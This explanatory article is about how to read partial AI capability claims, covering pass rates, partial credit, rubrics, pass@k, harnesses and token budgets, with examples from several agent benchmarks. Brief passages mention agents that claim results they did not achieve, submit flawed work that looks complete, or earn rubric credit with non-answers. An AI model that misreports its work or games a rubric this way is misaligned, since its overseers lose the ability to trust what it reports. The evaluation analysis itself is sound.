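# Partial AI capability claims: how to summarise and interpret benchmark and task-level results

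## What does it mean to say that an AI can partly do something?

A partial capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do part of a kind of work, usually expressed as a percentage. Companies make such claims about their own products, and journalists and officials repeat them. Most rest on tests in which a system tries a set of tasks, a person or a program marks the results, and the marks are combined into a percentage. Very different patterns of success and failure can lead to the same percentage, so the figure needs interpreting before anyone uses it to make plans.

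OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents are AI models that work on a computer over many steps, running programs and editing files. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on these tasks and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

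A reader could take "nearly half" to mean that an agent gets halfway through a typical research job, that it can do half of all such jobs and never the rest, or that it has an even chance of completing any given job. In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching over a model while it learns from data), 35% for launching those runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so the agent is not equally good at everything. For a researcher who wants to delegate a piece of such code, the 25% is a better guide than the overall 46%. The 25% is still ambiguous, because the agent might always succeed at the same quarter of these jobs, or succeed at each of them one time in four.

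### From one attempt to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A task is one unit of work with defined inputs and a criterion of success, such as reconciling a month's expenses. A subtask is part of a task, such as matching each receipt to a line on the bank statement. An attempt is one run of one system on one task. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often run several attempts at the same task. The pass rate is the share of those attempts that meet the criterion in full.

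The definitions of task and attempt follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The guide calls an attempt a "trial". It also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome it produces. An agent may end its run with a message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

A model can act only through surrounding software, called a harness, which controls how it reads files, uses tools and takes actions (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*). Faisal reports on ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks such as sorting files and answering long email threads. Its makers tested twelve models in five harnesses, with 53,100 graded runs in all. The choice of harness could change a model's score a great deal. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored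 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in one called Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, so each score describes the model and harness together.

### Five meanings of "partly"

"Partly" can refer to reliability, coverage, progress, quality or help, and one system may fall short in several of these ways at once.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best ShellBench score, 62.5%, but it passed all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If both figures cover the same runs, it must have passed some runs and failed others on more than 18% of the tasks. This is because tasks with three passes account for fewer than 50 of the 62.5 points, so more than 12.5 points come from tasks with one or two passes, each of which earns at most two thirds of its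 full share.

Coverage is the share of tasks that a system can complete at all under stated conditions. A system with narrow coverage may be perfectly reliable on the tasks it covers. Breakdowns by category hint at coverage. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. But each of these rates is an average over many tasks, so it combines reliability and coverage, as the headline figure does.

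Progress is how far a system gets through a task that it doesn't finish. An agent filing an expense claim might collect every receipt, match most of them and never submit the claim. A benchmark may count only finished tasks, in which case this progress doesn't show up in the result. Or it may give partial credit, which is a score between zero and full marks for an attempt that meets some of the criteria.

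An agent can also finish a task but do it badly. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's researchers supervise agents closely because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. UA.News reports that about 10% of ShellBench attempts with a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement.

An AI may also complete a task only with human help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that in the six months before OpenAI's September 2026 report on the same subject, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting only the unaided successes would cut the success rate for these tasks by more than half.

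### Three systems that score 50%

Suppose that three systems each try ten tasks ten times, which makes 100 attempts per system, and that every task consists of equal steps.

| System | Pattern | Attempts passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | Passes every task in five of its ten attempts | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Selective | Always passes five of the tasks and never passes the other five | 50 of 100 | 50% |
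| Halfway | Completes half the steps in every attempt and finishes none | 0 of 100 | 50%, with partial credit |

A user of the erratic system can't count on any single attempt. Repeating the task helps, as long as the user can easily tell a good result from a bad one. If attempts are independent, two give a 75% chance of at least one success and four give about 94%. Testers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The same system is close to useless for making payments or sending emails, where a mistake may be hard to undo. A job that needs three of these tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, will come out right one time in eight.

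The selective system is much more useful to a user who knows which five tasks it handles, because they can give it those and do the others themselves. A user who doesn't know has an even chance of success on a first attempt, as with the erratic system, but a single trial shows whether the selective system can do that task, so retrying doesn't help.

Success on an eleventh task is harder to predict, because the user would have to know what the five successes have in common. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over a "slice", a group of test items that share similar conditions. It warns against reading much into one failed item, since ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer may have caused the failure. If the selective system's five successes all involve spreadsheets and its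 five failures all involve email, the user has two slices and a fair basis for predicting the eleventh result. If the successes have nothing in common, they tell the user only about those five tasks.

The halfway system never finishes a task, so its pass rate is zero, but it may still save work. If it always gathers and sorts the receipts, a person can take over from there. It saves no work if the steps it completes are scattered through the task, or if checking them takes as long as doing them. A system that finished every task but earned half marks for quality would also score 50%, as would one that passed half its attempts with a person stepping in each time.

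An alternative to averaging is to classify each task by its chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible if that chance is below a value close to zero, and as reliably solved if it is above a higher value, δ. With δ at 0.9, the selective system has five reliable tasks and five impossible ones. The erratic system's ten tasks all fall in between, and the halfway system's ten tasks all count as impossible.

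### Reliable success and sufficient success

Whether any of the three systems *can* do the work is a separate question that depends on what an ability is. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

An evaluator who applies this account first decides which queries call for the ability and what counts as success. For "adding two-digit integers", the queries are pairs of numbers and success is the correct sum. The evaluator then sets background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. The model has the ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries it attempts. Testing different conditions matters because a poor prompt can hide an ability, much as bad lighting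 can stop an expert from telling a Ming vase from a forgery.

"Trying" here implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. An output counts as trying to add if addition explains it better than any rival activity does. Harding and Sharadin propose testing this by making small changes to the question. The answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but stay the same if the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to reply 57 to everything gets the original sum right but fails the test.

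AI models do sometimes succeed by coincidence. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model that had scored above 80% in some cases on a test of common sense. The test asks which noun a pronoun refers to. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the model nonsensical versions of the sentences, and it still chose the "right" noun at least 60% of the time, where guessing yields no more than 50%. Some of the original score evidently came from word associations.

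Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, starts from people instead. On this account, a darts player has the ability to hit the bullseye if she hits it in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Jaster calls this share the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the player's track record, which covers only the throws she has made. A benchmark result is a track record, and how well it supports conclusions about attempts that nobody has run depends on how closely those attempts resemble the ones in the test.

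Jaster's account of actions relies on intentions, and it is unclear whether language models have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for agents in the philosophical sense and attributes only dispositions to objects, such as a glass's disposition to break. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents and use "trying" as a stand-in for intention. Jaster also has a broader account that covers abilities such as digestion, in which a trigger replaces the intention. A task prompt could plausibly serve as that trigger.

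Harding and Sharadin's account does not by itself settle whether the erratic system has the capability, because they set no figure for "reliably". They say the threshold varies with the capability, and that even a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be cause for concern. A model that writes hate speech on half of all requests plainly can write it, but few people would say a model can file tax returns if it gets half of them wrong.

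A harness that ran the erratic system ten times and used a perfect checker to pick out a correct result would succeed 99.9% of the time. Harding and Sharadin treat most surrounding software as a background condition, so the ability would belong to the model. But they also think that especially complex scaffolding creates a new model, in which case the ability would belong to the combination. They regard the boundary between these cases as largely a matter of convention.

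The verdict on the selective system depends on why it fails. If it refuses the five tasks or misreads them as requests for something else, it isn't trying, and the evaluator discards those outputs. The remaining outputs are all successes, though Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. If it tries and fails, it lacks the broad ability and has at most a narrower one. If its five successes come from memorised answers, it has no general ability, only what Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific one, which is useful where the same tasks recur.

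The system that gets halfway through the tasks cannot do them under the test conditions. But if every run stopped because the harness cut it off, the system might finish with a longer limit, and under this account the evaluator must check whether it does.

Jaster allows for degrees of ability along two dimensions: reliability, the share of situations in which the agent performs the action, and achievement, how well she performs it. A toy formula combines them:

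SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is reliability, A is average achievement on a scale from 0 to 1 (with 0 whenever the agent doesn't perform the action), and m and n are weights that depend on what matters in the context. If both weights are one half and every finished task is flawless, the erratic and selective systems both have R = 0.5 and A = 0.5, for a total of 0.5.

If doing half a task counts as not doing it, the halfway system's total is 0. If it counts as doing the task badly, R is 1, A is 0.5 and the total is 0.75, which puts the halfway system above the two that finish tasks. Jaster offers the formula only as an illustration and doesn't insist on its details. Still, on any scale that mixes completion with quality, a decision about what counts as performing the task can outweigh everything the system did.

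The formula also cannot distinguish the erratic system from the selective one, whose proportions are equal, unless it is applied to a narrower ability, such as doing one particular task. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, makes a more basic objection: every plausible version of the view that an ability's fallibility is the share of tries that fail is mistaken. If he is right, a 50% failure rate may be good evidence that an ability is fallible, but the fallibility itself is something else.

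### Who chooses the situations?

The main objection to both accounts is that they leave the decisive choices open. Somebody has to say which situations are relevant and what proportion of success is enough, and the verdict changes with the answer. Machine-learning definitions have the same gap. According to *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

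To have the capability, a model must keep its average performance m, over a chosen range of queries Q and prompts P, clearly above a baseline τ, even when the wording changes slightly. If m is the share of tasks finished and τ is 0.4, the erratic and selective systems have the capability and the halfway system doesn't. If m is instead the share of steps completed, all three have it. If τ is raised to 0.6, none of them has it.

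Jaster accepts this dependence and attributes it to context. The person who ascribes an ability has certain situations and a certain standard in mind, and these determine what "can" means. That seems right about ordinary speech. People can say in one conversation that a pianist with a broken arm can play the piano, and in another that she can't, without confusing anyone. Published percentages are harder to interpret because the company that runs the test and the person who reads the result have different contexts. Harding and Sharadin propose fitting the queries and conditions to the setting in which people will use the model. This works well when someone has a particular use in mind, but less well for a headline for a general audience.

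A claim that an AI can partly do something is also easier to interpret if the situations it covers can be listed. A tester could try all 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit integers, but no comparable list exists for "research tasks". OpenAI's researchers shape the set of tasks by choosing what to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the company's caution that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in those choices.

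An agent's overall success rate can change a lot with the mix of tasks it is given, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, and the agent's success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code. Its overall rate is about 30% if monitoring makes up a tenth of the delegated tasks, and 52% if it makes up half.

The mismatch can also be between the test and the claim based on it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the claim is, what was tested and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which a test can't measure directly.

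Anka Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, applies the same questions to the 87% score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. The benchmark, GPQA, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Different readers might conclude from the score that the model reasons like a graduate student, that it can write a research paper, or that it can help with school homework. No GPQA task involves writing a paper, so whatever the score, the test covers none of the situations relevant to that claim.

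## How does one attempt become a score?

A benchmark's makers have to decide how to score each attempt before they can report an average. Suppose an AI system reads an invoice and fills in five fields: the invoice number, date, supplier, subtotal and total. It gets four right and misreads the total. Under all-or-nothing marking, an attempt scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so this one scores 0. Under partial marking, if each field carries equal credit, it scores 0.8.

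A weighted rubric makes some criteria count for more than others. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchy*, a proposed language for writing benchmarks, use the formula

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the attempt meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion. In their invoice example, the total has a weight of 5 and each other field has a weight of 1. The attempt that misreads only the total now scores 4/9 (44%), compared with 80% under equal weights. An attempt that gets only the total right scores 5/9 (56%), compared with 20% under equal weights. The weighted score may suit people who pay invoices better than people who file them.

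Some benchmarks grade answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. One example is AthenaBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Berriche, Shalby and colleagues examine in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). In one of its tasks, models rate the severity of software flaws on a scale that runs to 10. The score is 100 × (1 − D/7.7), with a minimum of zero, where D is the average difference between the model's ratings and the correct ones. A model that is off by exactly one point every time scores 87% without getting a single rating right.

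Averages of graded marks are easy to misread as pass rates. In *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues tested systems on a benchmark of 94 tasks from companies that use AI agents. The best system's average mark was 64.41 out of 100, which doesn't mean that it completed 64% of the tasks.

### Points along the way

Longer tasks have natural stages, and a benchmark can award points for each. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a simulated software firm with its own websites and AI-played colleagues, and gave agents 175 office tasks to do there. They divided each task into checkpoints and gave each checkpoint points according to its importance. They report two scores. The full completion score is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial score is

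$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

In one task, worth 8 points, the agent has to move unfinished work into the next planning period, tell the people responsible, measure how much of the code the tests cover, share a report and revise it after feedback. In the worked example, the agent moved the work (2 points), sent the messages (1 point) and downloaded the code but didn't measure the test coverage (1 of 2 points). It never wrote the report. It earned 4 of the 8 points, or 50%, which the formula halves to 25%.

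An agent gets the second half of the credit only if it completes the whole task. An agent with 7 of the 8 points scores 44%, and one with all 8 scores 100%. Xu and colleagues chose this rule to reward progress while giving agents a strong incentive to finish. The rule also keeps the score for any unfinished task below 50%.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Working backwards from the formula shows that it earned an average of 48.3% of the available points, so the same runs could be reported as 30%, 39% or 48%. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned about a quarter of the points.

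The choice between these figures also affects comparisons. With the same kind of agent software, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three and a half times as many tasks as GPT-4o, which completed 8.6%, but earned less than twice as many points.

### A tree of criteria

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, by writing the code, running the experiments and getting the published results. They worked with the papers' original authors to write a rubric for each one. Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, below it are the main contributions, and further down are ever smaller requirements. The smallest, 8,316 across the 20 papers, are criteria that an AI judge marks as passed or failed. The score of every larger item is the weighted average of the items directly beneath it:

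$$S(\text{parent}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, S(\text{child}_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The calculation starts at the bottom and repeats until it reaches the top. Weights stand for importance and not for difficulty.

For example, a paper might have a main finding with weight 3 and a minor finding with weight 1. Each has three equally weighted criteria: the code looks right, the code runs, and the result matches the paper. Suppose an agent writes code that looks right for both findings, but only the code for the minor finding runs and gives a matching result. The main finding scores 1/3 and the minor one scores 1, so the attempt scores (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1)/4, or 50%, even though the agent did not reproduce the paper's main result.

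The real results were more lopsided than this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the main experiment, 21.0%. It replicated none of the 20 papers, though a reader might take 21% to mean about four. A full replication scores 100%, and its best single run on any paper scored 45.9%. By weight, it met 35.4% of the criteria for writing code, but only 1.8% of those for running it and 0.7% of those for matching the papers' results. Nearly all of the 21% therefore came from code that looked right to the judge.

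Machine learning PhD graduates and students did better but showed the same pattern. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, with 72.4% for code and 8.9% for matching results. So a system with a low PaperBench score isn't necessarily far below a skilled person.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they could have marked only the results, since replication means matching them. They added the other criteria so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. On results alone, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o would both have scored 0.0%, but on the full rubric they scored 13.2% and 4.1%. This is a good reason to give partial credit in a research tool that has to compare weak systems, but not to tell the public that an agent can do a fifth of the work of replicating papers.

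A cheaper version of the benchmark marks only the code. With one version of the agent software, o1 scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Most of the credit went to code, which the judge marked least accurately. On a measure of agreement with human markers where 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.72 for code and 0.94 for results.

### One dinner, three scores

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, under which an attempt marked against a rubric passes only if it meets every criterion. The benchmark's 100 everyday tasks come from clusters of real requests to AI assistants, and each gives the agent realistic files, some of them out of date. Program tests mark ten tasks, and an AI judge marks the other 90 against rubrics of 5 to 13 criteria. Some criteria concern correctness and others safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

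In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four people that evening and write a short note about it. The user wants the note to recommend one restaurant, explain why the near misses were ruled out, and name the exact files that settled budget and timing. The agent has 180 files to search. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email says it is closed for a private event. Another has a free table, but at the wrong branch. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. Only Kesar Kitchen meets all the constraints.

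Of 531 attempts, 522 chose Kesar Kitchen. Only 152 met all nine criteria, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required sources. The other 48 failed in some other way. Their exact marks are unknown, so the average score, with equal credit for each criterion, is between 84% (if those 48 met no criteria) and 92% (if each missed just one).

| Attempt | All-or-nothing | Equal partial credit | Right venue alone |
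|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all nine criteria | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right venue, sources incomplete | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| Recommends the closed restaurant | 0% | at most 67% | 0% |
| Average of all 531 attempts | 28.6% | 84–92% | 98.3% |

The third row assumes the note fails at least three criteria: it names the wrong restaurant, recommends a closed one and doesn't rule that one out.

From the same attempts, a journalist could report that AI agents fail seven dinner requests in ten, that they do most of the job (84–92%), or that they almost always choose the right restaurant. The failure rate would mislead somebody who only wants to know where to eat. The claim about restaurant choice omits that most of the notes lacked evidence the user had asked for. The 84–92% figure hides both the correct choices and the missing evidence, because it doesn't show which parts went wrong.

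### Credit for the easy parts

The main objection to partial credit is that an attempt can earn it without doing anything useful. In Xu and colleagues' simulated firm, one task is to gather project figures and post a summary for coworkers, and opening the right page earns 1 point out of 5. In a tax-form task, contacting the finance director earns 3 points out of 8. An agent that sent the message but left the form blank would score 19%, even though half the credit is withheld from incomplete tasks.

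Criteria that forbid something can be easier still to meet. Five of the nine dinner criteria are of this kind, such as the one against recommending a meal that conflicts with an allergy. A note that said only "I couldn't decide" would meet all five as worded and earn 56% with equal partial credit. Not every safety criterion in ShellBench can be met this way. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school, so an answer that never mentions the child fails it.

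Partial credit also lets good work make up for a serious mistake. One guest's friend has left a private family note among the files. An otherwise perfect recommendation would score 89% whether it quoted the note or left out a source.

Defenders of partial credit can reply that these are faults of particular rubrics. A benchmark's makers can give preparatory steps little or no weight, hold back credit until the end as Xu and colleagues do, or give zero to any attempt that breaks a critical rule. These remedies work, but they depend on someone correctly judging what matters, and they make the score hard to interpret without the rubric. Partial credit is most informative when each part is useful on its own. Four correctly read invoice fields are useful, for example, but a downloaded copy of some code usually isn't.

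The value of a near miss can also depend on the user. Another task in Berriche and colleagues' audit asks models which group carried out a cyberattack. Qwen3.6, an openly available model, scored 32% (16 of 50 answers) under strict marking and 62% (31 of 50) when the marker also gave credit for related groups. A related group might give an investigator a useful lead, but naming one in a public accusation would be a serious error.

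### Failing over a detail

All-or-nothing marking avoids these problems, but it treats very different failures alike. The 331 dinner notes with missing sources received the same mark as a note that sent four people to a closed restaurant.

Koc and colleagues marked the same work again without the source requirement to measure its effect. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and the pass rate of Muse Wonder 1.0, a weaker model from Meta, rose from 39.7% to 55.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon gained only 3.1 points, and its lead over Muse Wonder Full, another Meta model, shrank from 11.3 points to 2.1. Much of that lead therefore came from a difference in how often the two models named their sources, so a user who doesn't need sources has little reason to prefer either model.

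The argument for strict scoring is that the user asked for the files. When records conflict, sources let someone check the answer without repeating the search, and users can't know in advance that the agent will be right 98% of the time. A looser rule would reward agents for ignoring part of the request.

This is a good argument for having a source criterion, but a weaker one for the criterion as written. The criterion requires five particular records: a group chat, a calendar, a list of past bills, a booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one attempt because it left out two of them. Equal partial credit across the nine criteria would soften the result, but the source criterion would still be all-or-nothing. A rubric with a separate criterion for each record would give more credit for the same note.

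Strict marking is also more sensitive to errors by the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an attempt has met, and that these errors are independent. A perfect attempt at a task with nine criteria would then pass only 83% of the time, but it would still average 98% if each criterion earned equal partial credit. Judging errors do occur in ShellBench. When Koc and colleagues had the judge mark 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

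### Finding the answer in the output

Before applying any of these rules, a marker must identify the system's answer. Even with multiple-choice questions, how it does this can change the score more than the choice of rubric does. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on 48,662 questions from the eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On the multiple-choice RedSage-Bench, Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with one method of identifying answers and 86.6% with another.

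One way to score a multiple-choice question is to have the model write a reply and use a program to search the text for the chosen option. Another is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and count the most likely one as its answer. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with written replies and 59.2% with probabilities. It beat Gemma-4 by 40 points under the first method and lost to it by 27 under the second. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in all cases. For somebody who plans to use the model in a chat window, written replies are closer to the intended use, provided that the program can find the answers in them.

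An attempt often has no single score, because the score depends on the rule for comparing the output with the correct answer. On the same outputs, Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its text had to match the correct answer exactly and 80.0% when the text only had to begin with that answer.

A benchmark must also either count unreadable answers as wrong or leave them out. In a task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score is 100% if unreadable answers are left out and 0.2% if they count as wrong. Neither figure is a good estimate of the model's ability, since it scored 70.9% under Berriche and colleagues' own standardised procedure. Counting unreadable answers as wrong does at least prevent a system from raising its score by failing to answer. Daniel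 and colleagues use this rule too, and they record unreadable answers separately from readable wrong ones so that a reader can see which kind of failure lowered the average.

Whether a badly formatted answer should fail depends on the benchmark's purpose. A program that receives the answer automatically may need an exact format, but none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test formatting. Berriche and colleagues therefore used an AI judge that graded answers by their meaning, and they standardised other settings, such as the prompt format and the limit on output length. With these changes, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

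## What does a success rate depend on besides the model?

After a benchmark's makers decide how to score an attempt, the success rate still depends on which tasks they select, how many attempts they run, how long each attempt can last and what software surrounds the model.

### Three rates from the same runs

Suppose that a system has a chance ρ of succeeding each time it attempts a particular task, and that the attempts are independent. Testers can then report three rates:

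$$\text{pass@}1 = \rho \qquad\quad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k \qquad\quad \text{pass}^k = \rho^k$$

As before, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k do. Pass^k suits a company whose agent handles refunds, because every customer needs a correct result. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

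Testers don't know ρ, so they estimate these rates from N recorded attempts, c of which succeeded. The standard estimates use every possible group of k attempts out of the N:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \qquad\quad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If a system succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, 4 of the 120 possible groups of three attempts contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. The estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is therefore about 97%, and the estimated chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 17%. Cubing the observed 60% success rate is simpler and gives 22%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

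For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the chance that at least one attempt passes, or that every attempt passes, for each task and then average across tasks. Calculating these rates from the overall pass rate can give very different answers. On ShellBench, Koc and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of the 100 everyday tasks, in every combination of five harnesses and three effort levels (settings for how much the model reasons). Astra passed 62.5% of all attempts. At least one attempt passed in 75.1% of the groups of three, and all three passed in 48.8%. If every task had a 62.5% chance of success on each attempt, these two figures would be about 95% and 24%.

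From the three published rates it is possible to work out how often Astra passed exactly one or two attempts:

| Attempts passed out of three | Astra's results | Expected if every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra usually passed either all three attempts at a task in a given setting or none, and it passed none in a quarter of these groups. Some of those failures were bad luck, since Astra would fail a task with an even chance of success three times in a row one time in eight. But a quarter is far too many for luck alone if the tasks were equally hard. Much of Astra's shortfall must therefore come from tasks it had little chance of passing in some settings, while it was close to certain to pass others. This means retrying helps less than the 62.5% suggests. After one failed attempt,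 another attempt at the same task in the same setting passed only 23% of the time, and after two failures only 13%.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend publishing the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency on the same task. It is 0 for the erratic system described earlier, which passes each task half the time, and 1 for the selective system, which always passes the same half of its tasks. For Astra on ShellBench it is about 0.63, if each combination of task and setting counts as a separate task.

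Mustahsan and colleagues ran a version of GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. At the hardest level, it answered 6.6% correctly with a correlation of 0.30, so most of the variation came from chance differences between runs. GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. They describe values of 0.75 or more as good reliability, but a system that failed the same tasks every time would also score highly. The correlation measures how predictable a system is, so a user also needs the pass rate to judge how well it performs.

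Extra attempts can also show that a model's failures are mostly due to unreliability. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so retrying removed nearly all its failures. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%, so more than two thirds of its failures remained.

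Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of the AI model Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks. The version with additional trial-and-error training had a pass rate 4 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the type of business. With five attempts per task, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes, without adding many new ones.

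### Attempts that run out of tokens

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* describes what a benchmark measures as a function with seven inputs, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026):

$$A(\mathcal{M}, \pi;\, D, I, E, H, B)$$

The expected success rate depends on the model M, the procedure π it follows, the distribution D from which tasks are drawn, the information I available, the environment E, the harness H and the budget B. A published percentage estimates that rate for one particular choice of all seven.

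The budget is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when testers raise this limit. The study tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation grew too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaced the older part with a summary.

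The models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the best one counted. An attempt ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on how each answer had scored and five without.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
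| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the average gains on a common scale. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that going beyond the usual limits adds little on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. For Terminal-Bench, that is largely because the new limit was only 37% higher than the top of the usual range. Models improved on it at close to the rate they did on FrontierMath, and all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on twelve tasks and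 the gains varied widely between models.

The effect of raising the token limit also depends on where the limit starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A reader would think a larger budget makes a big difference from that figure alone, but little difference from the 1.3 points alone.

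The study also drew on earlier tests of hacking skills. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, requires an agent to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

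On some benchmarks, extra tokens stop improving scores. McFadyen and colleagues count a score as levelled off if, at the token limit, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, but all ten models tested on the shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that gains on four other sets of tasks continued but shrank between 100,000 and 100 million tokens.

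When an attempt fails at the token limit, we know that the model didn't solve the task within that limit, but not whether it would have solved it with more tokens. Statisticians call such observations censored. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failed attempts in which the model received feedback ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro the figure was about 1%, and nearly all the other failures ended when the model repeated an answer. A repeated wrong answer is better evidence that a model is stuck, although the testers also chose the rule that ended those attempts.

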